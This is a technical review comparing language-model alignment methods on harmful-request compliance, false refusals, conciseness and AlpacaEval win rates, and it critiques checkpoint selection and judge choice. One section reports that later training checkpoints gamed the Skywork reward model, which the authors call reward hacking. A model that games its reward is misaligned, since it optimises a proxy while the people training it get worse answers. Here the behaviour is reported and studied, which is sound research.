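*Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2026) compared PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO on factuality, safety, conciseness, proactivity and diversity. KTO learns from single answers marked good or bad, and ORPO adds a preference term to ordinary fine-tuning. All four methods started from the same 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, which had already been trained on AlpacaFarm's instructions. Each method then trained the model on a mixture of general and safety preferences. Llama 3.1 70B judged the answers.

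The safety results were the clearest. The table shows how often each model complied with harmful requests at a sampling temperature of 1.0. Only the first set of requests resembles the training data.

| Method | Familiar requests (%) | BeaverTails (%) | DataAdvisor (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.5 | 58.1 | 91.3 |
| Best of 16 answers | 8.0 | 45.3 | 73.9 |
| ORPO | 8.5 | 41.6 | 45.8 |
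| KTO | 4.0 | 28.6 | 34.3 |
| PPO | 5.2 | 17.9 | 2.0 |
| DPO | 1.5 | 11.0 | 2.4 |

KTO looks slightly safer than PPO on requests like those in the training set. But KTO's model complied with a third of the 1,000 harmful DataAdvisor requests, while PPO's complied with 2%. That gap is too large to be sampling error, and it would not have shown up in tests that used only data like the training set. None of the trained models refused more than about 5% of harmless requests, so the safer models weren't simply refusing everything.

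Different methods did best on the other qualities. DPO's long answers made it the best at suggesting a constructive alternative when it refused (the team calls this proactivity), but also one of the least concise. PPO had the best balance of proactivity and conciseness. DPO and KTO kept their factual accuracy best on unfamiliar instructions. An overall win rate combines all of these qualities using the judge's unstated weights.

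The measures differ in reliability. The judge agreed with human annotators on 98.4% of the harmful requests and 77.6% of the factuality verdicts, but on only 63.2% of the conciseness verdicts. Each verdict had two options, so the last figure isn't far above the 50% expected from guessing, and PPO's advantage in conciseness is much less certain than DPO's in safety. Janiak and colleagues describe tuning only PPO's KL penalty, which they set high enough to keep the policy within 6 nats because false refusals rose steeply beyond that. The other methods might also have improved with tuning.

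A ranking can also change with the starting model. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, trained three small models with six methods on UltraFeedback. They mainly studied how training changes a model's internal representations, but they also ran MT-Bench. SimPO scored highest of the six methods on Llama 3.2 (6.62) and lowest on SmolLM3 (4.59).

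Most of these differences are probably noise, because each score is a mean of only 80 ratings. If single ratings have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the standard error is about 0.3, and on SmolLM3 all six methods score within 0.35 of each other. The exception is ORPO, which lowered Llama's score from 6.33 to 2.12 and Qwen3's from 7.35 to 5.41. Such large drops on two models but not on the third look more like the result of a bad setting than a general property of the algorithm.

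### DPO against PPO

DPO and PPO appear together in four of these studies, which makes them the best test of whether a ranking carries over.

| Study and test | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ivison and colleagues, 13B, UltraFeedback, mean of 11 benchmarks | 61.0 | 62.2 |
| Spangher and colleagues, 2B, summaries, win rate (%) | 69 | 58 |
| Spangher and colleagues, 2B, dialogues, win rate (%) | 69 | 59 |
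| Janiak and colleagues, 7B, BeaverTails, harmful compliance (%, lower is better) | 11.0 | 17.9 |
| Janiak and colleagues, 7B, DataAdvisor, harmful compliance (%, lower is better) | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Sinha and colleagues, SmolLM3 3B, MT-Bench | 4.70 | 4.94 |
| Sinha and colleagues, Llama 3.2 3B, MT-Bench | 6.45 | 6.23 |
| Sinha and colleagues, Qwen3 4B, MT-Bench | 7.39 | 7.37 |

The large gaps come from Spangher and colleagues, who used a variant of DPO that collects new preferences during training. This gives it the same advantage as PPO, which also trains on new answers. Ivison and colleagues tested DPO on stored pairs. Both teams could be right, because DPO may lose slightly to PPO when only PPO trains on new answers, and win when both do.

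The reward model is the other likely cause. PPO depends on it, and a weak one can ruin an online method, as happened in NVIDIA's experiment. Spangher and colleagues used a reward model with 2 billion parameters and say that training becomes harder when the policy and reward model are both small. They also note that Ivison and colleagues got better results from larger reward models. This suggests that PPO's rank depends as much on the reward model as on PPO itself.

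The studies agree more on KTO. DPO beat it at both model sizes in NVIDIA's study, on both tasks in Spangher and colleagues' study, and on all three sets of harmful requests in Janiak and colleagues' study. However, all these comparisons used paired data or labels derived from it, and KTO's appeal is that it can learn from unpaired answers.

### A rising reward and a falling win rate

*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) includes a case where the reward and AlpacaEval 2 give opposite results. The paper's method, DPPO, changes the rule PPO and GRPO use to limit each update. PPO and GRPO compute the ratio between a token's new and old probabilities, and stop pushing the new probability further from the old one once the ratio leaves a range of roughly 0.8 to 1.2.

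The ratio is a poor guide to how much the policy has changed. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio is 100 and PPO stops the update, though only about 1% of the probability has moved. If a token falls from 0.99 to 0.80, the ratio is 0.81 and PPO lets the update through, though 19% has moved. DPPO uses the size of the move instead. In its simplest version, it blocks an update that would carry a token further from its old probability once

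$$\big|\mu(y_t\mid s_t)-\pi(y_t\mid s_t)\big|>\delta$$

where $\mu$ is the policy that wrote the answer, $\pi$ is the policy in training, $y_t$ is the token and $s_t$ is the text before it. The team set $\delta$ to 0.15 or 0.2 in most experiments.

Most of Qi and colleagues' tests concern mathematics, where DPPO learned faster and more stably than GRPO. For a chat test, they trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts, with rewards from an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model. DPPO's mean reward was 51.32 after 150 steps and 70.27 after 450, compared with 36.70 and 45.24 for GRPO. But the later checkpoints had lower AlpacaEval scores, which they attribute to reward hacking, and they reported the model from step 150.

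| Model | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) | Mean length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 59.39 | 69.38 | 3,147 |
| GRPO | 77.05 | 72.20 | 1,756 |
| DPPO | 80.90 | 79.93 | 2,003 |

The judge preferred the model at step 150 to the one at step 450, even though the later model had a much higher Skywork reward score. The judge could be wrong, since nobody collected human ratings or ran tests with known answers on these checkpoints. But the Skywork score is more doubtful, because the 300 additional training steps directly optimized that score and not the judge's.

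At step 150, DPPO scored higher than GRPO on both the reward and AlpacaEval 2. But the reward was a bad guide to when training should stop, and a faster optimiser makes that problem worse. By step 150, DPPO had already passed the reward that GRPO reached at step 450. If both policies start to deteriorate at about the same reward, DPPO gets there in a third of the steps, so stopping both at the same step doesn't compare them at their best.

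That may have put GRPO at a disadvantage here, because GRPO might have kept improving after DPPO had peaked. The team doesn't give AlpacaEval scores for later GRPO checkpoints.

Length also affects how large the improvement looks. Both methods shortened the starting model's answers by more than a third. GRPO raised the raw win rate by 2.8 points and the length-controlled win rate by 17.7, so most of that second gain depends on how the regression used for length control treats shorter answers. DPPO leads GRPO by 7.7 points in raw win rate and 3.9 in length-controlled win rate.

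### Choosing the checkpoint by the reported score

Stopping at step 150 was sensible for getting a good model, but the published result is a problem because it comes from the same benchmark used to select that checkpoint.

Part of the bias from choosing the highest-scoring checkpoint is luck. Suppose a run has nine equally good checkpoints. At a win rate near 80%, each AlpacaEval 2 score has a standard error of about 1.4 points, and if the checkpoints' scores have a correlation of 0.5, about 1.0 point of that is independent noise. The highest of the nine scores will then be about 1.5 points above the true win rate on average. DPPO's lead is 3.9 points, and removing a bias of that size would leave 2.4. To be significant, a lead must be about 2.8 points in a paired test with the same correlation, or 4.0 in an unpaired test. The bias would largely cancel if the team had chosen GRPO's checkpoint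 in the same way from as many candidates, but they don't say how many they scored for either method.

The rest of the bias comes from the judge's preferences, because choosing a checkpoint by its score also selects for what the judge prefers. Adding instructions to the benchmark would reduce only the bias due to luck.

Choosing on separate prompts, as Sun and colleagues did, wouldn't have been enough with the Skywork reward. It would have scored step 450 above step 150 on any number of new prompts, so the choice required a third signal.

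### An old baseline and a missing judge

AlpacaEval 2 compares each model's answers with those of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo. Qwen3-4B-Instruct had a length-controlled win rate of 59.39% before Qi and colleagues trained it. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the usual starting point in 2024, is twice the size and scored 26.0% in the SimPO team's evaluation.

A high win rate makes algorithms harder to separate. Suppose one has an advantage of $\delta$ over another in log-odds. Near a win rate of $p$, with $n$ instructions, the gap between their scores is about $p(1-p)\,\delta$, and

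$$\frac{\text{gap}}{\text{standard error}}\approx\frac{p(1-p)\,\delta}{\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}}=\delta\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}$$

An experimenter needs the fewest instructions to detect a given advantage when the win rate is 50%. At 80%, detecting the same advantage takes 1.6 times as many, so AlpacaEval 2's 805 instructions are equivalent to about 515 at 50%. At 95%, roughly GPT-4's win rate against the first AlpacaEval's baseline, it takes 5.3 times as many. By this measure, AlpacaEval 2 has lost some of its power to detect differences between models but can still detect them.

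The simple instructions may be a bigger problem than the arithmetic. When two models answer an easy request correctly, the judge can compare little besides style.

Experimenters can recover the lost sensitivity by having the judge compare the two trained models' answers directly, since two similar models will split the wins almost evenly. We would expect DPPO's answers to beat GRPO's about 56% of the time, based on the two models' scores against the baseline. But this result can't be used to compare them with models in other papers, which is what the fixed baseline was for.

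Comparisons between papers have become doubtful because OpenAI no longer offers the original GPT-4 Turbo judge through its standard service. Researchers haven't settled on a replacement. Yang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 for their later AlpacaEval 2 experiments. Sinha and colleagues used GPT-5.4-mini on MT-Bench, but OpenAI could also withdraw that model.

An open model avoids that risk because anyone can keep a copy. Llama 3.1 70B, the judge in Janiak and colleagues' study, is the best-supported candidate because it agreed with human votes about as well as GPT-4 Turbo did in Gao, Liu and colleagues' experiment.

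Qi and colleagues describe their 80.90% as a new record on AlpacaEval 2's community leaderboard, but they don't name the judge alongside the score. If the judge was a newer model, the record is not comparable with the older entries. The comparison with GRPO would still be valid as long as the same judge evaluated both sets of answers.
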